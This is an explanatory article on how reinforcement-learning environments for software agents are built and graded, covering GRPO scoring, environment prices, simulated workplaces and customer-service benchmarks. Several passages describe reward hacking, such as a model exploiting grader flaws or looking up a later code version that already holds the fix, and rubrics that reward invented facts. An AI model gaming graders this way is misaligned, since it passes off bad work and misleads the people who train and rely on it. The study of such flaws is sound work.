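# Reinforcement-learning environments for software agents: how simulated workplaces and consumer tasks are built, and how the work done in them is graded

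## What is a reinforcement-learning environment for a software agent?

A reinforcement-learning environment for a software agent is simulated software, such as a copy of an accounting program or a booking site, in which a language model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the model, making the behaviour that led to high scores more common. The companies that develop language models, known as labs, use these environments to teach their models to operate software and to test how well they do it.

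The idea is older than language models, since researchers have long trained simulated robots in physics engines. In an early 2026 survey of the industry for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain trace the current wave to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and programming problems. Those subjects came first because a program can check the answers. Labs have since moved into office work, where some parts of the result, such as the total on an expense form, have a right answer, but others, such as the note explaining a high total, don't.

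### One task from start to finish

Suppose an employee returns from Chicago with three receipts: $412.00 for a hotel, $38.50 for a taxi and $96.20 for a dinner. The agent's instruction is to file an expense report for the trip, charge it to the sales department, and submit it for approval. The details are illustrative, but Barber and Denain list filing an expense report among the office jobs that labs now want environments for.

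The *agent* is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task. A language model on its own only produces text, so ordinary code around it, the *harness*, supplies its tools, prompts and context and passes its requests to the software. The *environment* is the simulated software and data, the actions the agent can take, and their effects. Here it consists of a copy of an accounting program, some fictional staff, a folder of receipts and five actions: list files, open a file, create a report, add a line, and submit. Submitting changes one field in the copy's database from "draft" to "submitted", without emailing a real manager or moving any money.

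A *task* consists of an instruction, a starting state of the environment and a grader. In this example, the starting state has the three receipts in the folder and no Chicago report yet. The same accounting program can be used for another task with different receipts and a different instruction. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often has just one, because a code repository is easy to set up. Some people in the field also use "environment" to mean a single task together with its software.

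An *attempt*, also called an episode or rollout, is one run of the agent at the task from start to finish. The agent opens the folder, reads the receipts, creates a report, enters the lines, picks the department and submits. The *trace*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the ordered record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The *end state* is whatever the databases, files and applications contain when the agent stops. The environment then returns to its starting state for the next attempt.

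The *grader* turns an attempt into a score. For this task, it can be a few lines of code that compare the end state with the *gold state*, which is the end state the task's author defined as correct. Here, the gold state is one report, submitted and charged to sales, with three lines that add up to $546.70. The score is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. Code that tests a fact without calling a model is called a *programmatic check*. When a lab uses the score in training, the score is called the *reward*.

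Even this grader can be wrong in both directions, though better code can fix both errors. If the code checks only the total, an agent that lumps everything into one line marked "miscellaneous" gets a 1 for a bad report, which is a *false pass*. If the code requires exactly three lines, an agent that sensibly enters the room and the hotel tax separately gets a 0 for a good report, which is a *false fail*.

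If the company also requires a written explanation for dinners over $75, code can confirm that the explanation exists, but it can't easily tell whether an accountant would accept it. To check that, the author needs a human expert or a *model judge* (a language model prompted to grade), usually working from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the task. The problem grows as more of the work is prose or design. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes how a vendor might sell a copy of PowerPoint for training a model to make slide decks. The package includes a rubric for the *deliverable*, the product that the agent hands in, and the vendor often hires consultants or designers to write the rubric.

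### From scores to a changed model

Suppose the agent attempts the expense report eight times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the attempts differ. Two succeed, and in the other six the agent either leaves the report in draft, types $385.00 for the taxi, or picks the wrong department.

How strongly should the training procedure react to each score? That depends on how hard the task is for this model, since a 1 on a task it nearly always passes is no news. One older method, PPO, estimates what to expect with an additional model, typically about as large as the one in training. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the extra model. It runs the same task several times and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model that chooses the actions.) Each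 attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts, with scores *r*, gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The scores for the eight expense reports are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean, and each failure is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for each success and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure.

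These values follow the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared distances by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size, as statisticians often do, gives +1.62 and −0.54. The scale of the scores doesn't change the advantages, because they depend only on each attempt's standing within its group. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, which gives the same advantages.

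The training procedure then applies an attempt's advantage equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced in it. This raises the probability of the tokens in the two good attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six bad ones. If the agent opened the wrong receipt twice before filing a perfect report, the tokens for those unnecessary clicks also get an advantage of +1.73.

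A limit called clipping keeps each update small. At the usual setting, raising a token's probability by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain in the training objective. *DAPO* points out that this holds back rare moves, since a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If the agent rarely looks up the travel policy before filing, a success that came from doing so makes the habit only slightly more common, and it takes many rounds to establish. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit to 28 per cent. After the update, the lab draws new attempts from the changed model and repeats the process.

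Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every score equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator are both zero. In practice, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every advantage is then exactly 0, so the probabilities don't change. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed. In either case, the lab has paid for eight attempts from which the model learns nothing.

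*DSPO* (2025), which trains an agent to search for information, discards such groups and keeps only those with mixed outcomes. It borrowed the technique from *DAPO*, which keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. When *DAPO* added this step to its other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. In the same experiments, the number of problems that the model solved every time kept growing during training, which left fewer useful ones.

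Tasks that the model almost never solves still teach, at a price. For a task with pass rate *p*, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts before a group contains at least one success and one failure:

$$E[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50 per cent, a little over 4 at 25 per cent, 50 at 2 per cent, and 1,000 at one in a thousand.

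A rare success counts for a lot. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to tasks that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. A grading mistake therefore does the most damage on the hardest tasks.

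Labs do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the labs follow GRPO. But any method that learns by comparing attempts at the same task depends on those attempts having mixed outcomes.

### Three uses, and what a wrong grade costs in each

Barber and Denain found that labs use environments for reinforcement learning, for testing models (benchmarking), and for collecting successful traces that a model then learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning is the dominant use, and an employee of one environment company estimated that it receives perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for this as for benchmarks.

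The same grader can be good enough for one of these uses and harmful in another. Take an agent that truly succeeds at 25 per cent of its attempts, and a grader that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the failures and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the successes. (The rates are assumptions, chosen for the arithmetic.)

In a test, the reported pass rate is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 26 per cent. This is only about one point above the true rate of 25 per cent, because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel out. But the ranking of two agents can be wrong if one tends to produce the kind of bad report that the grader passes and the other doesn't. Such a mistake affects only the score table, and the lab can correct it later by fixing the grader and regrading the stored attempts.

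Imitation trains the model only on attempts that the grader accepted. A false fail does little harm here, because the lab loses one good trace and can generate another. False passes enter the training data, and the model learns to copy them as if they were good work. At the rates above, they make up one in seven accepted traces. A person can read the traces before training to catch them, which takes little work because a single good trace is enough to learn from. Barber and Denain report that labs find imitation practical where good traces are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. One founder told them that labs behind the frontier tend to use it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get running.

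Imitation also has a limit, because a fixed set of traces becomes less useful as the model improves. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct solutions sampled from the starting model with training on correct solutions sampled from the model as it improved. The two methods performed similarly early in training, but the fresh solutions gave clearly better results later.

In reinforcement learning, each grade changes what the model learns to do, and false passes don't cancel false fails. If the grader in the earlier example of eight expense reports accepts one of the six bad ones, the group has three 1s instead of two. The bad report's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so the training procedure reinforces it as strongly as the two good reports, whose own advantage has dropped from +1.73 to +1.29. If the grader instead rejects one of the two good reports, that report's advantage is −0.38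 and the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

A false pass does the most harm on a task that the agent can't yet do. If the grader had correctly failed all eight attempts, the model would have stayed unchanged. With one false pass, the bad report gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the whole update comes from the grader's mistake. The updated model is then more likely to produce the same kind of bad report in the next round, get another false pass and shift further toward such reports. This is one cause of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

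### Who builds environments, and at what price

Most of this business is private, so Barber and Denain relied on interviews. They spoke with nine people and received written answers from nine more, at environment startups, large labs and smaller, newer labs. Their figures are estimates from mostly unnamed people, many of whom sell environments, and some figures come from only one person.

Specialised startups build environments, as do older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data and can staff a large project quickly. Labs also build their own, to avoid the suppliers' margins and to keep their training priorities secret. Makers of workplace software are natural partners for labs because they know their own products best, although the terms of these partnerships are mostly unknown. Copying existing websites takes a lot of rote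 programming, and according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, labs have outsourced much of this work because it is slow.

| Item | Reported price | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | several interviewees |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis, as cited by Barber and Denain |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee |
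| Supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter | interviewees at startups and a newer lab |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | two founders, independently |

Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. The estimate comes from Mechanize, a company that itself builds environments. If it is right, a lab that saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task risks wasting several times as much on computing.

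Buyers also care about difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or the looser standard of at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts (1.6 or 0.8 per cent). There is a minimum because GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, but it isn't a sharp one, because a group's chance of containing a success depends on its size as well as the pass rate. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, a group of 64 attempts, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, has a 73 per cent chance of containing a success, while a group of 16, as in *DAPO*, has a 28 per cent chance. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, and one founder would want a second person to solve it blind before trusting it. Some tasks with a zero pass rate are still useful in a collection, because they can become learnable as the model improves. A lab might retire a task once the model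 passes it about 70 per cent of the time, so labs have to keep buying new ones.

They increasingly buy office work: updating customer records, building spreadsheets, making slides from a brief. One founder, whose company sells environments, expected such workflows to "explode" during 2026, and investors have since backed that forecast. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported in July that the company had raised the money for simulated firms with support tickets, email and Slack threads. Plato, which pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in finance, accounting and HR, raised a smaller round in October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Funding rounds measure demand, but they don't show whether an agent trained in a fake office does better in a real one.

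Reward hacking was one of interviewees' two main worries. They consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the programmers' fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

The other worry was maintaining quality while producing more. One founder said experts are easy enough to find but hard to manage, and a researcher asked how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't having a language model write the tasks. Another complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Buyers in China seem to have had similar problems. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a trade report on the Chinese data business, describes model developers who began to measure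 how much purchased data helped their models, found that some of it was a mess and blacklisted the suppliers.

The business is large, though its exact size is unknown. In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to build more environments. It had also bought Deeptune, a startup that spent two years recreating hundreds of workplace applications (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). The valuation had doubled in about a year, and Mercor's chief executive claimed gross annualised revenue of $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That revenue covers all of Mercor's data work, not only environments. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend $500 million a year with American data companies. That figure also covers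 other data work, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) found no separate figure for environments.

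## How is a simulated workplace built?

A simulated workplace has five parts: the company's records, the applications or tools the agent uses to access them, the people and their messages, the tasks, and a reset that restores the same starting state before each attempt. TheAgentCompany, an early example from 2024, simulated a software firm where agents browsed the web, wrote code and messaged simulated coworkers. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents completed 24 per cent of TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks unaided.

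Later workplaces still have these parts, but their builders get the records in different ways. People write them, code generates them, or a search agent collects real files from the web. The choice affects the cost and how certain anyone can be about a task's correct answer.

### The five parts

A simulated workplace starts with its records, because everything else refers to them. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells environments, built CoreCraft, a fictional online shop for computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, warranty policies, promotions and rules about which parts fit together. Much of the difficulty comes from the links between records. To answer one customer, an agent may have to go from an order to a product, then to the product's compatibility rules and warranty, and then check for a current promotion. The builders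 also included flaws found in real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records.

Next, the agent needs a way to reach the records. CoreCraft has 23 tools, which are commands such as searchOrders and processReturn. The agent calls a tool by name with some values, and ordinary code looks up or changes the records and returns the result. Small design choices in these tools can make a task much harder. For example, CoreCraft's search returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all November orders for a product, it got exactly ten, reaching back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. Mehta and colleagues fairly count this as a failure to notice a clue, but many real interfaces return a total or a next-page marker, so some of the difficulty may be peculiar to CoreCraft.

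The people in the simulated company send requests, and also many messages that look like requests but aren't. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a company in which the agent gets one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files as of a certain date and has to find the open work without being told what to do. Hidden labels on the records mark answered requests, colleagues' work and background material, so a program can count the agent's mistakes. Across 17 models with three runs each, agents raised 1,663 tasks that the employee didn't have. In 60 per cent of these cases somebody had already answered the request, and in 28 per cent it was a colleague's job. A simulated inbox containing only requests the employee still had to handle would reveal neither error. If customers or colleagues need to reply to the agent, another language model usually has to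 play them, as a *simulated user*.

The tasks draw on all these records. In CoreCraft they range from looking up an order's status to repairing a customer's PC design, where the agent has to find the part that doesn't fit, propose a replacement and recompute the price. Mehta and colleagues add records only to support tasks, reasoning that a huge company is of little use if its tasks are trivial or repetitive. A possible drawback is that when every record supports some task, a strange record is itself a hint, whereas most strange records in a real company are irrelevant.

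The last part is a way to reset the simulated company. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which is only fair if they all start from the same state. In CoreCraft's training runs, each task gets 16 attempts, and each attempt has its own *container*, a sealed copy of the program and its data. If the agent processes a return in one attempt, its later searches show the return, but the other 15 attempts are unaffected. To reset the company, the training system only needs to start a new container.

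AutoBuddy lacks such separation. An employee's tasks for one date run one after another in the same workspace, so one task can change an account that the next depends on and make the next task's stored answer out of date. In each run, Chen and colleagues excluded between zero and seven of the 49 business-system tasks for this reason. They excluded an affected task only if the agent had failed it, so lucky passes still count. This can only raise the scores, though the effect is small with 120 tasks in total.

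A reset also has to restore the date. One request in AutoBuddy is to send all unsent invoices due before "today". If the software used the real date, more invoices would become overdue each week, and a gold state the author wrote in March would be wrong by April. AutoBuddy avoids this by giving each workspace a fixed date.

### Screens, tools or files

An agent can click through a copy of an application as a person would, call tools that act on the records directly, or work in a folder of files.

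| Access | What the builder has to make | Cost | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied application | Screens, menus and the database behind them | Highest: about $20,000 to $300,000 per copy, by Barber and Denain's figures | Any feature, error message or link to other software that the copy lacks |
| Tools | A database and one piece of code per action | Lower, since there are no screens to reproduce | Finding one's way through menus, and any action without a tool |
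| Files | A folder of documents and programs to open them | Mostly the cost of finding or writing the documents | Live systems, with their approvals, notifications and changes by other people |

Copied applications are the closest to what an office worker sees, but they are slow to extend. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCCUBENCH* that adding a subject area to WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, means deploying and configuring entire web applications. TAU-bench, in which agents call retail and airline tools, has the same problem, because extending it requires somebody to connect new real interfaces or write simulators by hand. Hu and colleagues make this argument in support of their own, less laborious method.

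Tools also make the work easier by showing the agent what it can do. An agent with a command named processReturn can see that returns are possible and which details it needs to process one, while a new employee might spend ten minutes looking for the right menu. The agent still has to do some searching. When asked to price a PC, Claude Opus 4.6 used CoreCraft's tool for custom builds and added up the components. It never tried the product search, which in other attempts showed that the shop sold the same configuration ready-made for less.

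A simplified copy of a program can have quirks that the original lacks. AutoBuddy includes stand-ins for widely used software, such as the helpdesk program Zendesk, the accounting program QuickBooks and Kubernetes, which manages computing jobs. In one attempt, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to report which of five training jobs had failed. It used 30 of its 51 calls for searches and lookups, and the lookups returned nothing until it put "training-run:" in front of each run's identifier. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same task in 20 calls. A model trained in this environment would presumably learn the prefix along with the job, and the prefix is useless anywhere else.

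### Building by hand

CoreCraft's builders did most of the work by hand. Annotators filled the simulated company with consistent records, and people who knew the field wrote the tasks and rubrics. The training experiment used 1,000 tasks for training and 150 for testing. Buyers and sellers have reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, 1,150 tasks would cost between $230,000 and $2.3 million.

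Some hand-built companies simulate office life in much more detail. Turing, another supplier, created Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer whose employees have salaries and personal lives. The details come from WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a radio station's summary of a report in The Atlantic. Such companies come with financial records, performance reviews, workplace disputes and gossip. Suppliers hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to recreate the work they used to do. One simulated legal case, a wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living facility, has more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

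Tasks that call for judgement often depend on background such as gossip. An agent that has to decide whom to ask for an urgent favour does better if it knows who is overworked. Agents can also learn bad habits from this background. Cirrus Sleep's employees often burn out and rarely take time off, and WOWO reports a worry that AI could pick up such norms.

Mehta and colleagues think the manual work is worth the money because a model they trained in CoreCraft also improved on outside tests. They credit the quality, diversity and realism of the environment, but they haven't isolated that cause. To do so, they would have to repeat the training in a deliberately worse CoreCraft, with synthetic tasks or simpler rubrics, and they list this experiment as future work. Surge also has a commercial interest in whether the manual work is worth paying for.

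Simulated companies written by hand are also hard to keep consistent as they grow. If a manager's personnel file records that she left in May, no other document can show her approving a budget in June, and somebody has to check hundreds of documents for such contradictions.

### Generating the company from rules

AutoBuddy's builders avoid most of this checking by generating a history first and the documents afterwards. The process has four steps.

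1. A language model expands a short description of the business into a profile, and the generator draws up an exact plan of the workforce.
2. The generator creates the positions, with dated employment histories, roles, projects and accounts. Access rights follow from these histories, so an employee can't open a folder that belongs to a team she hasn't joined yet.
3. It adds events, such as experiments, business transactions, payroll calculations and reports. People, projects and events form a network in which each fact has a period of validity, so a program can look up what was true on any date.
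4. It turns this network into mail, chats, calendars and files, and a language model writes the documents. Each document that a task refers to must match an exact revision and its underlying data. If one doesn't, the build fails.

The four steps are divided into 22 stages, three of which have to run twice. For example, the stage that creates events runs once before the payroll ledger is created and again afterward, because it needs the ledger's wage figures to produce headcount reviews.

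Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which an engineer must choose which of three training runs to promote at an AI lab. The lab allows runs to be compared only if they used the same training data. Run B looks best because it has the lowest loss (prediction error), but it used more data than the others, so the correct choice is Run A, the best of the comparable runs. In step 3, before the engineer's workspace is created, code determines this answer by applying the rule to the run records. The workspace then contains the evidence and a colleague's request, but not the answer. Because the answer is already determined, no person or model judge has to decide later whether Run A was a reasonable choice.

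Chen and colleagues ran their tests in a simulated company that spans six months and provides 120 tasks for 44 employees. In the two largest groups, 54 tasks involve writing a document or message and 49 involve work in business systems, such as closing the support tickets that meet the criteria in a stated policy.

Requests can be unnatural even when the records are consistent. In one case, a colleague emails an employee asking her to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date, and on the same day asks her by chat to send unsent invoices that are overdue. The generator created these as two separate tasks. GPT-6 Luna took them for conflicting versions of one request, asked which rule applied, sent no invoices and scored 0 on both. Chen and colleagues count this as the agent's mistake. Agents stopped to ask, or reported that they were stuck, in 28.9 per cent of the business-system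 tasks they attempted, often because of such pairs of requests. But many careful employees would also have asked, and a model that learns never to ask in this situation may not be a better assistant.

Other requests are oddly worded. In the chat about the failed training jobs, the sender asks for an email by writing of herself, by name, that she "still hasn't had anything on it by email". GPT-5.6 Sol found the right jobs, reasons and exit codes, but scored 0 because it replied in the chat.

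### Starting from real files

A builder can collect existing documents instead of inventing them for a company. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, describes WorkForge, a system that does this in four stages.

To build a simulated workplace, experts first describe how they do a piece of work. Their description becomes a reusable blueprint that lists the steps, the source material, the decisions and the deliverable. A teacher, for example, might describe how to test a class on a unit, compare the answers with a model solution, group the mistakes and write explanations for each group.

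In the second stage, a search agent searches the web for files that fit the blueprint, previews them and downloads them. One blueprint can produce several workspaces with different teaching material. The files keep their original folder structure, which the agent doing the task will later have to navigate. WorkForge then profiles each workspace, recording the role of each file, its structure and a list of facts that a grader can check. In the teacher's case, one such fact might be that 11 of 28 pupils got question 7 wrong.

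WorkForge writes a task only after these steps. It combines the blueprint with the profile to produce an instruction for the agent and a solution plan that the agent won't see. WorkForge rejects plans that refer to files that don't exist, and it checks the plan's main factual claims against the workspace. The evidence from this check goes into the rubric, which averages about 22 criteria. Code checks some criteria, such as those that require exact values, and a model judge scores the rest.

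In the final stage, an agent attempts the task, and WorkForge stores the trace with the scores. Training two models to imitate these traces improved their performance on five outside tests.

This procedure has produced 16,665 tasks, more than 14 times as many as in the CoreCraft experiment, in 40 professional fields. The average workspace has 42 files, and the average attempt takes about 32 steps.

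To test whether real files make a difference, the developers also built workspaces from the same blueprints twice, once with files from the web and once with files written by a language model. The real workspaces had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types. Their average size was 279 kilobytes, compared with 21.5 for the synthetic ones. In the synthetic workspaces, most of the relevant information was in a few files that were easy to identify, while in the real ones it was spread across the folders. An agent in a synthetic workspace of about eight files can open them all, so it gets little practice in searching.

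These figures describe the workspaces and don't measure how much a model learns from them. They also depend on what the developers asked the language model to write. AutoBuddy's workspaces are synthetic too, and its agents have to search a large volume of mail and chat. WorkForge's files are "real" only in a limited sense. They average under 7 kilobytes (279 kilobytes for 42 files), which is tiny for a slide deck or a scanned contract, and they come from web repositories, where few companies put their internal budgets or their arguments about them. These files give WorkForge realistic clutter, but it lacks the colleagues and business systems that AutoBuddy simulates.

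### A language model in place of the software

Much professional software has no public copy. Hu and colleagues cite the software used in emergency departments, customs offices and nuclear plants as examples. Their benchmark, OccuBench, therefore uses a language model to simulate the software and generate each tool's reply.

The builder gives this model a configuration *c*, which consists of rules for the simulation, a list of tools, a starting state and notes on what each part of the state means. For a hotel, the starting state might include the number of free rooms, with a note that the number falls after each booking. At each step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the simulating model *f* produces a new state *s* and a reply *o*:

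$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f(s_t, a_t; c)$$

In OccuBench, a language model simulates the workplace, and the agent sees only the model's replies. Conventional software keeps its state in a database, but here the state is only implicit in the conversation text in the simulating model's context. A new profession therefore requires a new configuration but no new program, which is how OccuBench covers 100 professional scenarios in 65 fields with 382 tasks.

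When a language model simulates the workplace, the state can drift. Suppose a hotel starts with 12 free rooms and the agent books three. A database will report nine rooms from then on, but a language model has to work out the number again from the conversation. After a dozen further calls, it may report ten, or offer a room that the agent has already booked. It may then base later replies on that mistake. An average OccuBench task takes about 16 tool calls, which gives such errors many chances to occur.

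One of Hu and colleagues' experiments suggests how much such a slip could hurt an agent, although it was designed to test how agents cope with unreliable software. When they told the simulating model to return occasional visible errors, such as timeouts, the average completion rate fell from 67.5 to 62.6 per cent. When they told it to leave out data without warning, the rate fell to 53.4 per cent. An accidental slip by the simulating model would look to the agent much like the second kind of fault, but could be worse because the deliberate faults disappeared when the agent tried again.

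The results depend heavily on which model simulates the software. GPT-5.2 was the best of 15 models at doing the tasks and the worst of those tested at simulating the software. With a capable enough simulating model, Hu and colleagues found 85.7 per cent agreement on which of two agents was better, and they conclude that the method is reliable. That seems right for large differences between agents. But about one pair in seven changes order, and four of the 15 agents scored between 64.1 and 65.2 per cent, a gap of about four tasks, so OccuBench gives little evidence about how those four rank.

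The starting state is easy to restore for each training attempt because it is just text, but the simulating model can reply differently to the same action from one attempt to the next. GRPO would then reward an agent partly for its luck with those replies. Hu and colleagues built OccuBench for testing and don't train on it.

### Why the facts should come before the task

AutoBuddy and WorkForge both settle the facts first, then write the task, and take the grader's criteria from those same facts, though they otherwise have little in common. Many people would instead think of a good task, list what a good answer should contain, and then produce the files. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* warns that criteria that aren't based on the workspace may demand things that no file supports.

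Suppose a language model writes a 20-point rubric for a supplier report and includes "mentions the delayed shipment from Rotterdam", although no file mentions a delay. If the grader requires every criterion to be met, all honest attempts fail and the model in training learns nothing. If the score is the share of criteria met, honest attempts all lose the same 0.05, which by itself does no harm under GRPO. But if seven of eight attempts score 0.80, and the eighth is equally good except that it makes up a delay and scores 0.85, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. That is as large as if it alone had succeeded at the whole task, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Training then makes the model more likely to invent facts.

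If the facts are set before the rubric is written, its author can trace each criterion to its source. For example, one CoreCraft criterion requires the answer to identify a power supply as too weak for the graphics card, which an expert can confirm from the records for the two parts. In OccuBench, the rubric is complete before the attempt begins, but the simulating model may make up some of the facts during the attempt. Hu and colleagues guard against impossible tasks by running each one several times and discarding those that no attempt solves. This shows that the remaining tasks can be solved with the simulating model they used, but another model might make up different facts.

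The right order doesn't prevent every mistake. If WorkForge misreads a table while drawing up the profile, the error can carry over into both the plan and the rubric. The two will then be consistent with each other, but a correct report will fail. Checking the plan against the files should catch some of these errors, unless the check misreads the table the same way.

Factual checks also cover only part of what makes a document good. For AutoBuddy's 54 document tasks, code can check whether the text contains the required facts, whether the agent consulted the right records and whether the document reached the right people. A review could meet all these conditions and still leave its main finding until the last page.

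## How are shopping, booking and other consumer tasks simulated?

Consumer tasks differ from office work mainly because the agent acts for an individual with personal preferences. An expense report has to follow a company policy, but someone who asks an agent to book a flight to Philadelphia may not mention their budget or favourite seat. The agent spends that person's money under the seller's rules. It can fail by buying the wrong thing or by promising a refund that the seller doesn't allow.

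Real websites are poor places for agents to practise because they change without notice, some block automated visitors, and the purchases are real. Sites that require a login are even worse because, as Microsoft's *Echoverse* explains, every attempt would write to a real account, nothing would reset that account before the next attempt, and the true state behind the screen would stay hidden.

Researchers have built simulated versions of consumer tasks. In WebShop, from 2022, an agent searched a simulated online shop for a product that matched a written request, but it could not ask a customer about the request. Newer environments add a customer, usually a simulated user.

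### A shop, an airline and a phone company

*$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company. The shop and the airline come from the earlier TAU-bench, and the phone company is new. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

| | Shop | Airline | Phone company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans |
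| Agent's tools for reading records | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent's tools for changing records | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Customer's own tools | none | none | 30 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 | 114 |

The agent's prompt contains the company's policy. In the simulated shop, the agent must identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode. Before it changes an order, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It may cancel an order only while the order is pending, and only if the customer no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake. The policy also forbids subjective recommendations, such as which of two air purifiers is nicer, so graders don't have to judge the agent's opinions.

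The simulated user has a script that sets out why the customer is calling, what they know and what they want. In one script, a customer named Ivan Hernandez asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to remove the air purifier. If that's impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If that's impossible too, he'll keep everything.

The policy determines the correct action in each case. An agent can change the address, payment method or product options of a pending order, but it can't remove an individual item. The refund for a cancelled order goes to the original payment method. So if Ivan paid by credit card and the order is pending, the agent shouldn't cancel anything, and the gold state is the original database, unchanged.

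The database would be the same if the agent had ignored Ivan, so checking it isn't enough to tell whether he got an answer. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an attempt at a retail or airline task passes only if the final database is right and the agent has told the customer all the essential information.

Ivan's script ranks his preferences in advance and covers every case that can come up, which is why code can score the result. Real customers often find out what they want only when they hear the options.

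### One request from first message to score

Barres and colleagues build the phone company's tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the tool calls that repair it, and code that tests the result. A program applies the repairs in advance to confirm that the problem is fixed after the last one and not before. The faults can be combined into 2,285 possible tasks, from which the researchers picked 114.

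In one of these tasks, John Smith's phone starts in airplane mode with a loose SIM card. He writes that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The agent asks who he is, looks up his account by phone number, and then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see any signal bars.

The simulated user then calls a tool that reads the simulated phone. The result shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. The user reports only the airplane mode and the missing signal, because the agent asked about nothing else.

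The agent has him turn off airplane mode, but the signal doesn't come back. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and put it back in. The phone now shows full signal. He thanks the agent and outputs a marker that ends the conversation.

A function scores the attempt by looking up the phone's service status. The status is "connected", so the attempt passes. Nothing else counts in the phone company's tasks, so an agent that was rude to John or took twice as long would get the same score.

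The tasks are hard partly because the customer controls the phone. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent all the controls and a written summary of the problem, success rates rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Both models date from spring 2025 and today's are far stronger, but an agent that works through a customer still has to give instructions the customer can follow.

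### When the simulated user makes a mistake

John is scripted to express mild frustration if the first fix doesn't work, but in the published trace he calmly asks what to try next. This slip is harmless, though other deviations from a script can decide the score.

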